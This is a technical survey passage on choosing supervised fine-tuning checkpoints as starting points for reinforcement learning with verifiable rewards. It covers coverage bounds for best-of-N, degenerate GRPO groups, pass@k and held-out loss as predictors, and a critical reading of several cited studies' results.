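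A tester should extend the accuracy curve past its peak and score the selected answers with a measure independent of the selector. If a fine-tuned checkpoint peaks earlier or later than the reference, each should use its own best N, chosen on separate problems. When accuracy falls while pass@N rises, the remedy is a better selector or a smaller N rather than more variety.

### A theorem about coverage

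Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a formal account of what best-of-N needs from a model. They compare the model with a reference distribution, such as the source of the training answers, and define the coverage profile:

Cov_N = the chance that a reference answer y has π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

Here x is a prompt, π is the reference distribution and π̂ is the model. The coverage profile is the share of the reference's answers that the model makes at least N times less likely than the reference does. Despite the name, a high value means poor coverage. The profile also differs from coverage in the pass@k sense.

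For a task with right and wrong answers and a perfect selector, their result is

(reference's success rate) − (best-of-N success rate) ≍ Cov_N

where ≍ means equal up to a constant factor and the number of samples is proportional to N. The simplest case shows why. Suppose the reference always gives one particular correct answer to each problem. Cov_N is then the share of problems on which the model gives that answer a probability of 1/N or less. On all other problems, N samples include it at least 63% of the time and 3N samples at least 95% of the time. Only the problems that Cov_N counts can stay out of reach.

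Chen, Huang and colleagues show that if the reference is correct only 10% of the time, the shortfall is about ten times the profile at N/10. For example, if the profile at N/10 is 1%, the shortfall is about 10%.

They say a good profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed, but it is necessary only in the worst case. Suppose every reference solution to the dollar problem splits the money into five shares, and the model always solves x + 4x = 100 instead. The model makes every reference solution extremely unlikely, so Cov_N is 1, yet its first answer is always right. The profile penalizes the model for each solution it loses, even when it has another correct one.

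The theorem also explains why a good average loss does not guarantee good selection results. The model's excess loss, or KL divergence from the reference, is the average of ln(π/π̂) over reference answers, while Cov_N measures how often that logarithm reaches ln N. A few answers with enormous ratios can hide behind a good average. The two are linked by a bound:

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1), for N above e

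With an excess loss of 1 nat and N = 256, at most 22% of the reference's answers can be that badly covered. Like Skobelev and colleagues' bound on collision probability, this bound soon becomes useless as answers get longer. The paper's main theorem shows that the profile can improve faster than the loss during training and doesn't necessarily worsen with answer length. In a small graph-reasoning experiment, the divergence fell throughout training, but the profile began to get worse. At large N, the profile predicted pass@N better than the divergence did.

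Testers usually can't compute the profile because it requires the reference's probability for each answer. They can if the SFT data came from another model and that teacher's probabilities are available. They then score held-out teacher answers with both models and count how often the teacher's log-probability exceeds the student's by at least ln N. This compares exact wording, so small per-token differences can add up. A gap of 0.01 nats per token over 600 tokens makes an answer 400 times less likely, even if the student often writes the same solution in other words. The count is therefore sensitive to lost answers but estimates lost successes poorly, and pass@N measures those directly.

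## Measuring the effect on later reinforcement learning

Best-of-N draws on answers that a model can already give, but reinforcement learning changes the model itself. A checkpoint with high scores may improve much less during RLVR than one with low scores. Running the same reinforcement learning from each checkpoint and comparing the results measures this directly.

### Running the comparison

The tester takes several checkpoints from one ladder and trains each with RLVR on the same problems, with the same group size, learning rate, number of steps and scoring program. SFT and reinforcement learning both add random variation, so the tester should repeat both stages with at least three seeds. Five checkpoints with three seeds each require 15 RLVR runs.

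Each run should produce four measurements:

- Final pass@1, along with the score before reinforcement learning.
- Final pass@k, at the k that users will need and at a larger one.
- The speed of learning, such as the number of steps until pass@1 reaches a level chosen in advance.
- The share of degenerate groups, meaning groups whose answers all get the same reward. The tester should count these on the training problems throughout the run, and list all-right and all-wrong groups separately.

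The curves should start at step 0, measured with the same sample count and settings as later steps. Otherwise, a run that damaged the model can look like one that made slow progress. Comparing scores at a fixed step is also safer than comparing each run's highest score, which noise inflates.

The choice of training problems can favour one checkpoint. Teams often drop problems that a model always or never solves, since GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem. Aphale and Liu filtered their problems with a checkpoint from the middle of the ladder, keeping those it solved between 1 and 14 times in 16 attempts. Every run then uses the same problems, but they suit the middle checkpoint best. Filtering with an unrelated model avoids that bias.

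A single recipe may also suit some checkpoints better than others, much as a single sampling temperature does. If one checkpoint does badly, a short sweep of learning rates will show whether it is a poor starting point or the recipe just doesn't suit it.

### When a group gives no signal

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p, and GRPO samples g answers to it. All of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^g and all are right with probability p^g, so the chance of a degenerate group is

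(1 − p)^g + p^g

The variance of the rewards within a group measures how much there is to compare. If each right answer earns 1 and a share r of the group is right, the variance is r(1 − r). The average of r is p, and the average of r² is p² + p(1 − p)/g. Subtracting the second from the first gives the expected variance:

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

Many versions of GRPO divide each answer's advantage over the group average by the group's standard deviation. Every mixed group then has the same variance, so the share of degenerate groups is the better measure of how much signal the model gets.

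With groups of eight, more than half of a problem's groups are degenerate when p is below 0.083 or above 0.917. The lower threshold is 0.159 for groups of four, 0.042 for 16 and 0.021 for 32. Doubling the group size only roughly halves this threshold, so using larger groups to learn from very hard problems takes many more samples.

The invented checkpoints A and B, used earlier to show how pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls, differ greatly on this measure. A solves every problem with probability 0.3. B solves 40% of the problems with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.01.

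| Groups of eight | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.30 | 0.366 |
| All answers wrong | 5.8% | 55.4% |
| All answers right | 0.0% | 17.2% |
| Degenerate groups | 5.8% | 72.6% |
| Expected reward variance | 0.184 | 0.037 |
| Degenerate share calculated from average pass@1 | 5.8% | 2.6% |

B has the higher pass@1, but 73% of its groups are degenerate, compared with 6% of A's. In the last row, which puts the average pass@1 into the formula, B appears to have almost no degenerate groups. Its average of 0.366 is far above the threshold, even though most of its problems are far below it. The formula is convex in p, so using the average can only understate the share of degenerate groups. The tester therefore has to apply the threshold to each problem separately.

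Degenerate groups matter more when all eight answers are wrong, because the model misses a chance to learn. When all eight are right, it has little left to learn from the problem anyway. On B's hard problems, all eight answers are wrong in 92% of groups.

A tester can estimate these quantities before any reinforcement learning. If c of n sampled answers to a training problem are correct, an unbiased estimate of the degenerate share is

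[C(n − c, g) + C(c, g)] / C(n, g)

The expected reward variance, averaged over problems, equals (pass@2 − pass@1) × (g − 1)/g. At a given pass@1, a larger spread of success probabilities across problems reduces this variance and so the learning signal. The difference between pass@2 and pass@1 is 0.21 for A and 0.04 for B. These figures describe only the start of the run, since the success probabilities change as the model learns.

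### A ladder where more SFT led to worse results

Aphale and Liu ran this kind of comparison on two code models in a workshop paper from June 2026. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with worked answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and saved five checkpoints between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs. They then trained each checkpoint for 400 steps of GRPO on about 1,100 other problems, using groups of eight answers and rewarding only programs that passed every test.

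They repeated the ladder with three seeds and tested every model on 40 HumanEval+ problems. They drew 128 samples per problem before and after reinforcement learning, and 20 per problem every 50 steps during it.

| SFT epochs | Token entropy before (nats) | pass@1 before | pass@10 before | Peak pass@10 during (20 samples) | pass@10 after (128 samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.663 | 0.806 | 0.597 |
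| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.660 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.655 | 0.671 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.675 | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.700 | 0.481 | 0.553 |

Increasing supervised fine-tuning from 1.0 to 5.8 epochs raised pass@1 from 0.151 to 0.187 but lowered the peak pass@10 during reinforcement learning from 0.806 to 0.481. A team that chose the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 would have chosen the one with the lowest peak pass@10.

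DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B showed no such inversion under the same recipe. Between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs, its pass@1 before reinforcement learning rose from 0.351 to 0.413, and its peak pass@10 stayed between 0.86 and 0.89. With 128 samples, all four DeepSeek checkpoints improved by 0.003 to 0.024 and kept the same order.

Aphale and Liu attribute the difference to a self-reinforcing cycle. Long SFT lowers token entropy, so the answers in a group become nearly identical and get the same reward. The model then receives no useful gradient and deteriorates further. With the first seed, the 5.8-epoch Qwen model's pass@1 was 0.020 at step 200, so by the formula 85% of groups were degenerate. DeepSeek's pass@1 was always at least 4.2 times the threshold of 0.083, so by their explanation the cycle never started.

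They also tried two remedies on Qwen, with one seed each. The first was a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting point. It lowered the peak from 0.824 to 0.684 for the 1.0-epoch checkpoint and from 0.527 to 0.461 for the 5.8-epoch one. They tested only one penalty strength.

The second was label smoothing, which lowers the SFT target probability of the example's token from 100% to 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over the vocabulary. The smoothed 5.8-epoch checkpoint had the highest pass@1 of any in the study, 0.600, but the worst reinforcement learning result, a peak pass@10 of 0.214. Aphale and Liu conclude that entropy is necessary for successful training but not sufficient.

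### What missing gradients do not explain

A missing gradient can stop a model from improving but cannot by itself make it worse. With the first seed, the 5.8-epoch checkpoint's pass@1 fell from 0.187 at the start to 0.085 by step 50, before the average crossed the threshold, and to 0.020 by step 200.

Aphale and Liu suggest that weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and leftover momentum in the optimiser caused the further decline. Both effects look too small to explain it. Momentum normally fades within tens of steps. Weight decay would shrink the weights by less than one part in a million over 400 steps, at the decay setting they used for SFT and the learning rate they used for GRPO. Harmful updates from the remaining mixed groups are a more likely cause.

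The pass@10 scores are also evidence against near-identical answers. If every sample for a problem were practically the same program, all would pass or all would fail, and pass@10 would be close to pass@1. At step 200, pass@10 was 0.176, nearly nine times pass@1 and close to the 0.183 expected if the model solved every problem with probability 0.020. The correct answers were therefore rare but spread over many problems. The wrong programs may still have resembled one another, since pass@10 does not measure their similarity.

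The deeper checkpoints also did not start with less to learn from. The share of groups of ten in which every answer is wrong is 1 − pass@10, which was 34% at 1.0 epochs and 30% at 5.8. These figures come from the test problems, so the shares on the training problems may differ. The 85% figure has the same limitation, because Aphale and Liu calculated it from average pass@1 on the test set and did not count groups during training.

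In their conference abstract, Aphale and Liu say that the threshold classifies both models correctly before any reinforcement learning. In the full paper, however, every Qwen checkpoint starts above the threshold. The 5.8-epoch checkpoint, which had the worst peak, starts highest, at 2.3 times the threshold.

The label-smoothing result is even harder to reconcile with the explanation. At an average pass@1 of 0.600, the formula gives under 2% degenerate groups, although the true share could be higher if the success rate varies between problems. Yet the peak pass@10 was 0.214, and pass@10 cannot be below pass@1, so pass@1 must have fallen from 0.600 to 0.214 or less within the first 50 steps.

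The starting score of 0.600 needs checking. When sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, a model that fully learned the smoothed targets would pick a random token at about one position in ten, so few of its programs would work. The model may have learned the targets only partly, or the evaluations may have used different settings.

#### The entropy reading

Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the first token of the answer. The first 100 steps of SFT had taught the model a fixed format, with reasoning before the program. Their measurement may therefore reflect how predictable the model's opening is, and it leaves out the hundreds of later tokens where solutions can differ.

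Even as a warning sign, this entropy gives mixed results. It fell by 47% between Qwen's first and last checkpoints and by 54% between DeepSeek's, but the drop did no visible harm to DeepSeek. Across Qwen's 15 combinations of checkpoint and seed, the peak had a rank correlation of 0.69 with entropy and −0.75 with pass@1. But all the checkpoints come from the same kind of run, so anything that changes steadily with training will correlate with the peak.

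#### The larger evaluation

With 128 samples per problem, the Qwen checkpoint from 1.9 epochs scores highest after reinforcement learning, at 0.643, rather than the one from 1.0 epochs, at 0.597. The gap between the 1.0-epoch and 5.8-epoch checkpoints shrinks from 0.325 to 0.044. On this evaluation, pass@10 fell during reinforcement learning for all five checkpoints, and none ended up matching the 0.700 that the 5.8-epoch checkpoint had scored beforehand.

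The two evaluations should differ somewhat, because the smaller one reports each run's peak. But the 5.8-epoch model scored 0.553 after training, above its reported peak of 0.481. With the first seed, the 1.0-epoch model ended within 5% of its peak, at 0.78 or more, yet its average over seeds in the larger evaluation is 0.597. Both evaluations use the same estimator and apparently the same 40 problems and temperature, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

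The discrepancy also affects the practical advice. Aphale and Liu say that screening checkpoints by entropy improves pass@10 by 0.090 over choosing the checkpoint with the highest pass@1. That figure compares the 1.9-epoch checkpoint with the 5.8-epoch one, but the 1.9-epoch checkpoint counts as risky under their entropy cut-off of 0.18 nats. On the averages over seeds, only the 1.0-epoch checkpoint passes the cut-off, and choosing it would improve pass@10 by 0.044.

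The second check stops a run if entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150. It would not have stopped the run from the 3.8-epoch checkpoint, even though that checkpoint had the second-lowest peak. The experiment is reasonable evidence that reinforcement learning went worse from the later Qwen checkpoints under this recipe, but weak evidence that lost variety was the reason.

### What reinforcement learning does with several good strategies

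Even when reinforcement learning succeeds, it may not restore variety that SFT removed. Dang and colleagues proved this for a bandit, a simplified problem in which the model repeatedly chooses one option from a fixed list. Several equally good options earn a reward of 1, and one bad option earns 0.

Their first result concerns REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes a sampled option more likely in proportion to its reward. They add a KL penalty with strength β for moving away from the starting model. If training converges, the good options keep the same proportions relative to one another as they had at the start.

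Training settles only when reward − β ln(final probability / starting probability) is the same for every option, so each option's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β). The good options have equal rewards, so training multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor.

Suppose that half of a model's answers to the dollar problem take a wrong approach, and that the other half use the four valid openings in the proportions left by five SFT steps. With β = 0.2, reinforcement learning gives:

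| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Five" | 0.420 | 0.834 |
| "Brad" | 0.035 | 0.070 |
| "Let" | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| "The" | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| Wrong approach | 0.500 | 0.007 |

Accuracy rises from 50% to over 99%, but "Five" still opens 84% of the correct answers, as it did at the start.

Dang and colleagues prove that without the penalty, and with small enough steps, REINFORCE and GRPO both end up choosing a single good option with probability 1. Among equally good options, the more probable one gets sampled and rewarded more often, so its lead tends to grow. This result is for unlimited training. A real GRPO run may slow down long before the other good options disappear, because a group of answers that are all correct produces no update.

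The first theorem fits Karouzos and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning after SFT changed Olmo 3's semantic diversity by only about 5% in either direction. But they measured diversity across all answers, while the theorem concerns proportions among the good ones.

The theorems do not show that narrowing harms accuracy, because every good option in the bandit earns the full reward. Narrowing harms accuracy only on problems where the favoured method fails and a suppressed one works. The bandit also treats each problem in isolation, whereas a language model can apply what it learns on one problem to others.

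### A late checkpoint that destabilised training

Long SFT can harm later reinforcement learning for reasons that may have little to do with output diversity. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model to run Python code while it works on maths problems. The training examples came from GPT-OSS-120B, which tends to write short pieces of code and reuse their results. The team then started reinforcement learning from the SFT checkpoints after epochs 1, 8 and 16.

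Only the run from epoch 8 remained stable. The epoch-1 model had learned to call the tool often but not to use it well. Many of its calls repeated earlier checks or looped, and more of its answers hit the length limit. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues argue that rewarding only the final answer then made these problems worse.

The epoch-16 checkpoint failed even though its pass@1 was higher than that of epoch 8. The clearest difference was the train–inference mismatch, which was about five times as large at epoch 16. RLVR systems often use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute the updates, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. The updates are then computed as if a slightly different model had generated the answers, and the error can be severe for very improbable tokens.

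Cheng, Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger mismatch to overfitting. On their account, the student had begun to copy accidental features of the teacher's answers, such as their length. Text returned by the tool adds to the difficulty, because the model did not write it and may assign it low probability. This explanation is plausible, but testing it directly would require a run from epoch 16 with the mismatch removed.

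Missing gradients are a less likely explanation here because the published recipe includes dynamic sampling, a technique that usually discards degenerate groups and samples others to replace them. Training collapsed when each batch of answers was used for four updates, and making one update per batch largely solved the problem. A checkpoint that fails under one recipe may therefore succeed under another.

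The comparison uses only one checkpoint from each phase of SFT, so it cannot locate the best stopping point precisely, but it does show that stopping too early or too late can hurt later reinforcement learning. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing the checkpoint by pass@k and answer length instead of training loss. They used 8 epochs for the 30B model and 12 for a 4B one.

### Too little SFT, and the wrong kind

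*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, December 2025) found that stopping SFT early clearly harmed later reinforcement learning, while continuing it did not. The study used invented biographies and questions about them. Some questions required facts the model had memorised, and others required facts given in the prompt. SFT taught these two skills separately. Reinforcement learning then used questions that needed both, such as finding the job of a new editor's business partner when the prompt names only the editor.

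They ran GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from four SFT checkpoints:

| SFT steps | Training loss | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | Poor at every level of difficulty |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | Much better |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | About the best |
| 4,000 | 0.0004 | No further gain and no loss |

By the last checkpoint, the model had nearly memorised its training answers, and its average entropy on the test questions was 45% lower than at 3,000 steps. First-token entropy on the Qwen code ladder fell by a similar proportion. Reinforcement learning still worked just as well from the last checkpoint, so an entropy drop of this size does not by itself make a model a bad starting point.

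The task may explain why the lower entropy did no harm. Each question has one chain of facts leading to one answer, so the model has few alternative methods to lose, whereas a programming problem usually allows more.

The kind of SFT data mattered more than the amount of training. Cheng, Yin and colleagues compared the model that had learned the two skills separately with one fine-tuned directly on the combined questions, then gave both reinforcement learning on combined questions:

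| SFT data | Familiar question types, before and after | Questions with unseen relations, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 26.8%, 82.0% | 22.4%, 50.5% |
| Combined questions | 71.9%, 79.3% | 26.1%, 33.1% |

The model that started 45 points behind on familiar question types finished slightly ahead. On unseen relations, such as a family or work relationship that no training question had used, it finished 17 points ahead. Averaging three training runs of each recipe gave a similar gap on unseen relations, 48.8% against 31.5%, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

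Coverage before reinforcement learning did not set a fixed limit either. For the model taught separate skills, at k = 512, pass@k was well above the SFT model's after reinforcement learning. For the other model, the two pass@k curves met at about k = 32. Cheng, Yin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning created new skills in the first case and only made existing answers more likely in the second. The first case also fits a simpler description, that the model learned to combine skills on questions it sometimes solved and then applied this to questions it had almost never solved. The bandit theorems do not cover this kind of transfer.

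### Finding the cause of a bad run

When a late checkpoint trains badly, the tester can change one suspected cause at a time and repeat the run.

To test for missing signal, the tester replaces degenerate groups until every update contains the same number of mixed groups. If the late checkpoint then keeps up with the early one, degenerate groups were holding it back. The number of extra answers needed to fill each batch shows how much more sampling it takes to make up for the missing signal.

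If the tester suspects that training is unstable, a lower learning rate and a single update per batch should help. The tester should also record the train–inference mismatch and the share of answers that hit the length limit, because both can reveal problems before accuracy falls.

Testing whether lost variety affects reinforcement learning requires two starting models that have similar success probabilities on each problem but use different numbers of correct methods. Li and colleagues' GEM loss might provide such a pair, since it barely changed the quality of single answers. The tester would fine-tune one model with GEM and another with ordinary SFT on the same data, keep the training problems on which their success probabilities match, and run identical reinforcement learning from both. A difference in final scores would be much better evidence about the effect of variety than a difference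 between early and late checkpoints, which also differ in how much they have learned.

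## Which measurements predict downstream usefulness

Running reinforcement learning from every candidate checkpoint shows which one is the best starting point, but it takes a lot of compute. Kang and colleagues, in their study of maths models, ran each recipe at least four times, and one run took up to five days on eight GPUs, or 960 GPU-hours. A measurement made beforehand could avoid most of that computation if it predicted which models would do well.

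Teams usually pick the checkpoint with the highest pass@1. Another measurement helps them only if it is better than pass@1 at predicting how checkpoints or datasets will rank on later results.

### How to score a predictor

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings. The tester ranks n models by the predictor and again by the final result, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, and computes

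ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

R² measures how closely predictions match the final scores themselves. The tester fits a straight line to some of the models, uses it to predict the scores of the others, and divides the sum of squared errors by the sum of squared deviations from the mean. R² is one minus this ratio, so it is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the mean every time.

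A high rank correlation across only five checkpoints is weak evidence that a measurement predicts downstream usefulness. A measurement that ranks the five correctly except for swapping two neighbours has a correlation of 0.9. But 10 of the 120 possible orders give a correlation of at least 0.9 or at most −0.9, so an unrelated measurement does this well about 8% of the time. If six unrelated measurements are tested, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will do this well.

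The tester can find the loss from a wrong choice, which neither score measures, by computing the regret. Regret is the final score of the best candidate minus the final score of the candidate picked using the predictor. A predictor with a modest correlation can have zero regret if all its mistakes are among the weaker candidates.

### The largest test so far

Kang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained hundreds of models and used over a million GPU-hours. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-NeMo-12B on worked maths solutions, then trained them with GRPO. The final score was pass@1 averaged over seven maths benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2025.

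A higher score after SFT often did not lead to a higher score after reinforcement learning. Training for eight epochs on the same examples gave a higher pass@1 than training for two, but a visibly worse result after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions raised pass@1 faster than training on randomly chosen ones, but led to a lower final score. In one comparison on 500 MATH problems, Llama models trained on more varied, unrepeated data were 5 points behind those trained on repeated data before reinforcement learning and almost 6 points ahead afterward. Some repetition still helped. In most experiments, two passes through half the data did better than one pass through all of it, both before and after reinforcement learning.

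Kang and colleagues then tested pass@64 and held-out loss as alternatives to pass@1. In one set of experiments, they varied the number of examples and epochs. In the other, they kept the training procedure fixed and varied which examples went into the dataset. Each table cell gives the rank correlation with the final score, followed by R² on the models left out of the fit, which used about half of the models.

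| What varied | Starting model | SFT models | pass@1 | pass@64 | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training settings | Llama | 16 | 0.75, 0.64 | 0.95, 0.88 | 0.94, 0.88 |
| Training settings | Mistral | 10 | 0.78, 0.29 | 0.92, 0.57 | 0.90, 0.79 |
| Datasets | Llama | 17 | 0.69, 0.58 | 0.94, 0.92 | not comparable |
| Datasets | Mistral | 12 | 0.70, 0.73 | 0.98, 0.98 | not comparable |

Pass@64 was a better predictor than pass@1 in all four rows, which is the best available evidence that coverage after SFT predicts the result of reinforcement learning. Held-out loss ranked the models about as well as pass@64 and gave better estimates of the final scores for Mistral. Measuring it takes almost no compute, because the model only has to score existing answers. Kang and colleagues found that held-out loss tracks how much a model will gain during reinforcement learning, and they suggest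 using it together with pass@1. A team can drop any checkpoint that has both a lower pass@1 and a higher held-out loss than another.

The paper's main results slightly exaggerate the advantage for Llama. The paper describes the fit as using half of the 16 models, but the published R² of 0.57 for pass@1 matches a fit to only 5. A fit to 8 gives 0.64.

### How far the correlations reach

Each correlation is based on few models. For the 16 Llama models, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.85 to 0.98 for the pass@64 correlation and 0.39 to 0.91 for the pass@1 correlation. These intervals overlap, but the difference could still be real because both predictors were tested on the same models. A better test would be to resample the models repeatedly and compare the two correlations each time.

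The dataset correlations were computed on even smaller groups. Kang and colleagues sorted the models into three groups by the amount of SFT and averaged the groups' correlations. Mistral's groups average four models. Two of the three had a perfect correlation for pass@64, but four models fall into the right order by chance one time in 24.

Held-out loss cannot be used to compare datasets, because it equals the model's excess loss plus the entropy of the example answers, which varies between datasets. Suppose one dataset always opens the dollar problem with "Five" and another uses the four openings equally often. Models that had learned these datasets perfectly would have losses of 0 and 1.39 nats on the opening, so the narrower dataset would look better.

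Kang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B but left it out of the correlations because its final scores were similar whatever SFT it had received. Several kinds of SFT substantially raised its pass@1 but lowered its final score, so pass@1 was especially misleading for this model. Because the correlations exclude it, they don't show whether pass@64 or held-out loss would have predicted the lower final scores.

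Pass@64 and the final score were measured on the same seven benchmarks, so any peculiarity of those benchmarks affects both numbers and strengthens the correlation. That cannot explain why pass@64 predicted the final score better than pass@1, which was also measured on those benchmarks. But the correlation is likely to be weaker for a team that measures pass@64 on one set of problems and cares about another.

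The task differs from a team's usual choice in two ways. First, the amount of training data varied widely, from 10,000 examples to several hundred thousand in some experiments, so a predictor can score well by separating good models from very poor ones, even if it can't rank models of similar quality. Second, Kang and colleagues took the best score from at least four runs, with several checkpoints per run, as the final score. A team that does only one run will get a score closer to the average.

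### Why coverage should predict the result

The case for pass@k is that reinforcement learning with GRPO can reinforce a correct answer only after the model has produced one. If the model learned to solve on its first attempt every problem it could previously solve within k attempts, pass@1 after training would equal pass@k before it. In Kang and colleagues' runs, the model made 16 attempts at each training problem in each of three epochs, or 48 in total, so k = 64 is a natural choice.

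Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RLVR works roughly this way. They compared models before and after RLVR on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small k, but the starting models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Pass@256 also fell during training, while pass@1 rose.

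Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers were lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind them on the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The starting model also gave reasonable probability to the reasoning that the trained model produced. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely and does not create new ones, whereas SFT on a stronger model's answers can add new ones.

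Others dispute the general claim. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that, after reinforcement learning, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B stayed well ahead of their starting models as k grew. However, the experiment stopped at k = 16, before most of the crossings that Yue and colleagues saw. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The method finds problems at the edge of what the model can solve, supplies guidance from a teacher on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Since the new reasoning came from a teacher, this result fits what Yue and colleagues say about learning from a stronger model. The experiment with invented biographies is harder to reconcile with their account, because reinforcement learning raised coverage at k = 512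 without a teacher.

Pass@k can be a good predictor even if Yue and colleagues are wrong, because the checkpoints' ranking would not change if reinforcement learning added about the same amount of new ability to each. If they are right, it can still be a poor predictor, because their claim only sets an upper limit on the final score, and models do not reach it. For all six RLVR algorithms that they compared, pass@1 after training stayed far below the starting model's pass@256, so two checkpoints with the same limit can finish far apart.

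Unlike the models considered here, the maths models in their study had not been through SFT before RLVR. The programming and visual models had already been instruction-tuned.

### Checkpoints that pass@k does not rank

On Aphale and Liu's Qwen code ladder, pass@64 barely varied while the checkpoints' results after reinforcement learning differed, though by less in the larger evaluation. Pass@64 had little chance of ranking these checkpoints because they all scored about 0.9 or more. If most candidates score above about 0.9, a tester should choose harder problems or a smaller k.

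Aphale and Liu also considered the ratio (pass@k − pass@1) / pass@k as a measure of spread. It stayed above 0.84 throughout reinforcement learning, even for the checkpoint whose pass@1 collapsed. The ratio approaches 1 as pass@1 falls towards zero, so it gives its highest readings for spread when the model almost never succeeds.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, found further exceptions when they changed the SFT loss. They ranked 19 models by pass@1 on logic puzzles before and after the same reinforcement learning, and the ranking changed considerably. For Qwen3-1.7B, a loss that ignores low-probability tokens gave the best score after SFT and the worst after reinforcement learning. Rankings by pass@k at large k and by majority-voting accuracy did not always match the final ranking either.

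This does not contradict Kang and colleagues, who kept the loss fixed and varied the data and training length. Changing the loss alters which tokens the model learns from, and models trained with different losses may have the same coverage on a test but respond differently to further training. Evidence that pass@64 is useful for choosing a dataset therefore doesn't show that it is useful for choosing a loss.

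#### Evidence from robots

In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) studied the same trade-off in models that control robots. These models first learn to imitate human demonstrations, which corresponds to SFT, and are then trained further. Here, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts from the same starting position succeeds. As imitation training continued, pass@k peaked earlier for larger k, while pass@1 often kept rising.

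Sun and colleagues compared an earlier checkpoint with the final one from the same run. The two had similar pass@1, but the earlier checkpoint had higher pass@k at large k. It was the better starting point for reinforcement learning and for further imitation training on new tasks. They also retrained models on the successful attempts of each checkpoint:

| Task | pass@1, from earlier or final checkpoint | pass@32, from earlier or final checkpoint |
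|---|---|---|
| Threading | 37.1%, 32.1% | 88.6%, 81.2% |
| Mug cleanup | 55.8%, 50.2% | 91.4%, 86.6% |

This supports using large-k pass@k to choose between checkpoints with similar pass@1, but it does not work as a general ranking. Some much earlier checkpoints had even higher coverage but lower pass@1, and they overtook the others only on some tasks and only after enough reinforcement learning. A team with a small budget for reinforcement learning should therefore give more weight to pass@1 than a team with a large one.

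The final checkpoint had also overfitted to its demonstrations, so lost coverage may not be the only reason it did worse. Robot models produce continuous movements rather than text, so the result is at best indirect evidence about language models.

Sun and colleagues also devised a way to choose a checkpoint without running the robot. At each moment in held-out demonstrations, they sampled many actions from the model and measured how far each was from the human's action. The smallest errors indicate whether good actions remain available, and the largest indicate how reliable the model is. They therefore averaged the lower and upper halves of the errors separately, scored each average from 0 for the worst checkpoint to 1 for the best, and picked the checkpoint whose lower score was highest. On a real robot, this checkpoint beat the final one by 10 percentage points on pass@1 and 20 on pass@5.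 The robot made five attempts from each of 20 starting positions, so the pass@5 gain amounts to success from four more positions.

### Entropy as a forecast

A tester can measure token entropy quickly, so it would be convenient if it predicted the result. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, proposed a law that links the two during training:

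R = −a × e^H + b

Here R is the model's test score, H is its average token entropy, and a and b are constants. Reinforcement learning usually lowers entropy as it raises the score. Once entropy reaches zero it can't fall further, so the score levels off at b − a.

From a starting entropy of H₀, the remaining gain is a × (e^H₀ − 1). If two checkpoints had the same a, one starting at 0.2 nats would have about twice as much to gain as one starting at 0.1. In the formula, the final score depends on a and b, not on the starting entropy, although Aphale and Liu cite the law as showing that initial entropy determines how far reinforcement learning can go. Both a and b vary between models and datasets, so a tester has to estimate them from the early part of a run. The law is therefore better suited to extrapolating a run that has begun than to choosing between checkpoints beforehand.

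Several results count against entropy as a way to choose checkpoints. It fell by about half on the DeepSeek code ladder and in the biography experiment without harming later training, and label smoothing, which spreads probability over more tokens, was followed by the worst result on the Qwen ladder. Aphale and Liu explain when entropy can mislead with a simplified model that has one correct option of probability p. If H_wrong is the entropy among the wrong options, then total entropy rises with p only while

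H_wrong < ln((1 − p)/p)

The right side is zero at p = 0.5 and negative above it. In this simplified setup, once a language model is right more than half the time, any further gain in accuracy lowers its entropy. Low entropy can therefore mean that the model has lost useful alternatives or that it has become more accurate.

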